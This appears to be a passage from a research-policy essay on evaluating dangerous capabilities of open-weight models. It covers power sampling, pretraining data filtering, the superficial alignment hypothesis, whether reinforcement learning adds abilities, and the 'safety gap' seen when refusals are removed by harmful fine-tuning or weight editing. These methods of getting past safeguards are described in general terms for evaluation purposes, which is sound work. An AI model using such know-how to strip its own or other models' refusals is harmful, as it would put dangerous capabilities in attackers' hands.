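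For people with few resources, the added risk from power sampling depends on whether someone has published a version of the model tuned to follow instructions without refusing. These people can't fine-tune a large model themselves, so until such a version exists, power sampling may help them get more out of the base checkpoint. Once it exists, power sampling adds little, because base models follow instructions poorly and the tuned version would suit most of these people better. The added risk is therefore greatest soon after a release, or for models that nobody has modified in this way.

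For most releases, omitting a fine-tuning test leaves a bigger gap in the evidence than omitting a power-sampling test. A developer that can run only one should fine-tune. A developer that does no fine-tuning but publishes base weights should at least run a power sampler on them, because otherwise it has no evidence of what the weights can do beyond ordinary use.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

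Removing hazardous material before pretraining is a safeguard that power sampling can't undo, because a sampler can't supply facts that the model never learned and can't work out. Unlike safety tuning, it also applies to base checkpoints.

Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences. They cite several studies, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in which models pretrained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. The filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, and Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best unlearning methods.

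Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or lets it find through a browser. An attacker could give a filtered model the missing documents and then use power sampling to help it reason about them. Researchers also don't know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. For example, OpenAI's cuts to gpt-oss's biology data left no large gap in its test scores.

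The filter also has to target the right material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a general pretraining filter for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says that filters for individual harms will come later. That may help explain why Beam had so much knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Reflection did exclude operational hacking material such as malware source code, but Beam still solved nine of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of the medium ones. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't filter out of a model meant for programmers.

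## Whether safety tuning adds new abilities

Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining limits what a model learns, whereas safety tuning works on a model that may have learned it already. People who argue about what post-training changes often run three claims together:

1. Safety tuning adds no dangerous ability, because it only teaches a model to refuse.
2. Instruction tuning changes a model's style and format, but not what it knows or can do.
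3. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks only sharpens what the base model could already do.

Each claim is about a different part of post-training, so one can be true while another is false. Power sampling is direct evidence only on the third claim, because Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning.

Power sampling is a poor model of safety tuning, because base models are usually unlikely to write refusals. Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with a particular answer 20% of the time and a particular apology 1% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 would raise the odds against the apology, relative to the answer, from 20:1 to 160,000:1, whereas safety tuning has to lower them. Power sampling is a somewhat better model of instruction tuning, but if a base model often continues a question with more questions, power sampling could make it do so even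 more often.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The second claim became prominent in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

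Only 13 of the 1,000 examples contained toxic or malicious requests, each paired with a full or partial refusal. The tuned model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. These few refusals probably didn't teach the model anything dangerous, so this also fits the first claim. But the result is weak evidence about hard reasoning, because the test prompts were mostly everyday requests, for which style matters a lot.

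In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how its base model ranked the token at each position. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and many of these were connecting phrases, disclaimers and words of refusal such as "cannot". Lin and colleagues then gave untuned models a prompt with three example exchanges and some general instructions. On a broad set of 1,000 requests, two strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their tuned versions.

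The token counts understate the change, because at each position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. In a 400-token answer, 6% is 24 tokens. If the base model gave each of those a 5% chance, its chance of choosing all 24 would be about one in 10^31. A small share of changed tokens can therefore amount to a very different answer. This doesn't show that tuning added knowledge, because the base model might still convey the same facts in other words.

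Later work suggests that the hypothesis is too simple. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores in mathematics, coding and other areas kept improving with the number of examples, following a power law. If tuning taught only format, scores should level off after a few examples. They also found that suitable post-training made models better at absorbing new knowledge.

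Part of the disagreement was over what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer, and on that definition reasoning tasks require more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring information instead:

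C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

If a short program is enough to adapt a model to a task, the model already contains most of what the task requires. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The experiments used checkpoints from before the last part of base training, when the Allen Institute added instructions and worked reasoning, so that material can't explain the result.

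Higher scores took far more information. The best score from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's own weights, so the program was in effect a new model. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. In these tests, post-training made high scores much easier to reach and raised the best score. The post-training data included the training data for this test, which may explain some of both effects.

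Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite Karan and Du's work as evidence for the hypothesis, because a sampler is a short program that doesn't change the model's weights. However, program length doesn't account for running time. A few hundred lines of code can require a hundred times as much computation as ordinary generation, so a capability that a short program can elicit may still take a lot of computation to use.

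### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

Much of the case for the third claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compares models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

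The researchers also read some of the solutions to check whether the base models were only guessing. Among the grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, it had reached the right answer to 25, and for 24 of those it had written at least one sound solution. In a second check, on two competition problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same average probability per token as its own likelier ones. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score at every number of attempts, so post-training can add ability even if RLVR did not.

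Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They found that some problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Most of the training went to problems the model could already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 100%, and more training on that problem can only make the answers less varied.

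One method gives most weight to problems with few or no correct answers. When all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO provides no training signal, but this method makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others.

| | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
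| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. On two other mathematics tests, pass@256 was the same as the base model's or 0.2 points higher. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but rather weak evidence that it widens that range.

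Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger effect. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The gain is partly distillation, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. But a few dozen worked examples were enough, which matters for misuse risk.

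Longer training may also matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to explain why some researchers found that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve new problems while others found that it narrowed the range they could solve. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied GRPO. GRPO training on the common digits reduced the range of images the network could classify within several attempts. Training on the rare ones first widened that range and then narrowed it, because the network began to forget the common digits.

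A similar trade-off has been found in language models. On this account, long training adds most in areas that pretraining covered badly, where the model has little to forget. Pretraining covered competition mathematics well, and most of the evidence for sharpening comes from that area. If the account is right, the mathematics results are a poor guide to specialised laboratory work, which is much rarer in training text.

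### Agents

The evidence for new abilities looks stronger when a model has to act, see the result and act again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a small collection of texts. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training questions reduced the number to 73.

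Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. After training, the model could answer five questions it could not answer before and could no longer answer one, but these numbers are too small for much confidence. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so results on a few questions can evidently change by chance.

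Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage. On four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries, trained agents beat the original models however many attempts both were given. Yet the trained agents' individual steps were no better on average. When both versions of Qwen3-4B faced the same situation in a programming task, the trained version chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time.

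The trained model recovered from mistakes better than the original model. After the researchers inserted an error, it chose the better step 67.3% of the time and finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns, presumably because they had no time to recover.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to behave like the trained one. It gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but the differences accumulated over a whole successful attempt, and the trained model gave the full sequence about 10^99 times the probability that the original did. The earlier check on average probability per token can miss this problem, because a small difference at each token can make a long solution practically unreachable. The original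 model might still succeed by another route, but a sampler that starts from its probabilities would be unlikely to find this one.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from training by replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens with borrowed ones, which is consistent with the same view.

### Why pass@k cannot settle the question

Guessing inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* includes a set of probability problems with only 30 different correct answers among them. The untrained model solved all of the problems within 8,192 attempts, but someone guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve over 99.9% within 256 attempts.

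The paper also reports results at minimum levels of reliability. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, the model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time before reinforcement learning, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Training made the model much more reliable, although a comparison at very high k would have favoured the untrained model on some of the same problems.

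Any test also stops after a limited number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, there is a 60% chance that 256 attempts will all fail. Some problems that seem to have become solvable may therefore have been solvable all along. This matters less when the total pass@256 rises, because new successes then outnumber losses.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 checkpoints. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They take the high accuracy at 256 attempts as proof that the model already had the knowledge, and they found little change in how well its internal activity revealed reasoning errors. But a small increase in ability could also explain the rise to 96.9%.

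How much reinforcement learning seems to add also depends on what counts as a base model. In the programming tests of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. If a developer moves worked solutions from post-training to pretraining, reinforcement learning will seem to add less, although the finished model may be no different.

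Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning adds ability depends on the state of the model it starts from. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step of a task but never combined the steps into a full solution, and reinforcement learning didn't help them. After a little training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning helped a great deal.

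The distinction between sharpening and new ability also becomes less clear when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to 16.8%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 2% to 77%.

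To test this, the researchers trained models only on single steps of unfamiliar algebra and then gave them problems with two to five steps. Accuracy on single steps predicted accuracy on longer problems well. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle learned to combine skills in ways that pass@k doesn't reveal. "Sharpening" accurately describes the change in each step, but someone who needs the whole problem solved has gained an ability they didn't have before.

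### Is it enough to test the tuned model?

If safety tuning adds refusals but no abilities, the tuned model will tend to show less than its weights can do, which is a reason to test it without the refusals. The policy argument that a test of the tuned model covers everything because tuning adds nothing is therefore invalid, even if its premise is true.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. They tested instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning a model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing its weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing.

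The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests with safeguards and up to 95% without them, but their accuracy on the biology part of WMDP barely changed. Refusals can't lower the WMDP score, because the test takes whichever answer letter the model rates most likely. The result therefore supports fairly directly the first claim, that the safeguards changed the models' compliance but not their knowledge.

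Dombrowski and colleagues estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on WMDP. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, scores mostly stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size. A tester who looked only at the models with safeguards would have seen almost no increase in the score.

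The growth may be steeper than these scores suggest, because random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right. After correcting for guessing, the score roughly doubles, from about 40% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest. But multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of practical help. The same study also found that removing the safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to harmless trivia questions noticeably worse, while removing them by editing the weights did not. A tester who uses only one removal method could therefore underestimate the gap.

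These experiments show that refusals hide knowledge. But they only compare tuned models with each other, so they can't show whether earlier post-training made the models more capable. Testing that would require comparing a base model with its post-trained version, with refusals removed, on the same dangerous tasks and with good prompts for both.

### Is the base model equally dangerous?

The same premise is doubtful when it is used to argue that a base model must be as dangerous as the finished one. Post-training seems to improve abilities that practical misuse would often depend on, such as following a long set of instructions, using tools and recovering from errors. Even if a base model could write every command in a cyberattack, it might almost never produce them in an order that works.

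A skilled team can do its own post-training, though, and results from short programs and small sets of teacher solutions suggest that this sometimes takes little data.

On some tasks, the base model could also be the more dangerous of the two. When Chen and colleagues continued ordinary RLVR from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts and recognise a success might therefore prefer the earlier model. If the same thing happens on hacking tasks, testing only the final checkpoint would miss the earlier model's higher success rate over many attempts.

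### Reliability without new ability

Suppose a model's chance of giving a correct laboratory plan rises from 2% to 50%. Pass@256 rises only from 99.4% to practically 100%, so by that measure the model has learned nothing new. But if each plan takes a month to try, someone testing them one at a time would need 50 months on average before the improvement and two months after it. A novice who can't tell a good plan from a bad one would get very little from the original model, even if one of its answers were correct.

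Reliability matters less when attempts are easy to repeat and success is obvious, as in much of cybersecurity. When failure has serious consequences or is hard to recognise, greater reliability can turn a model that poses little risk into one that gives real help, whether or not that counts as a new ability.
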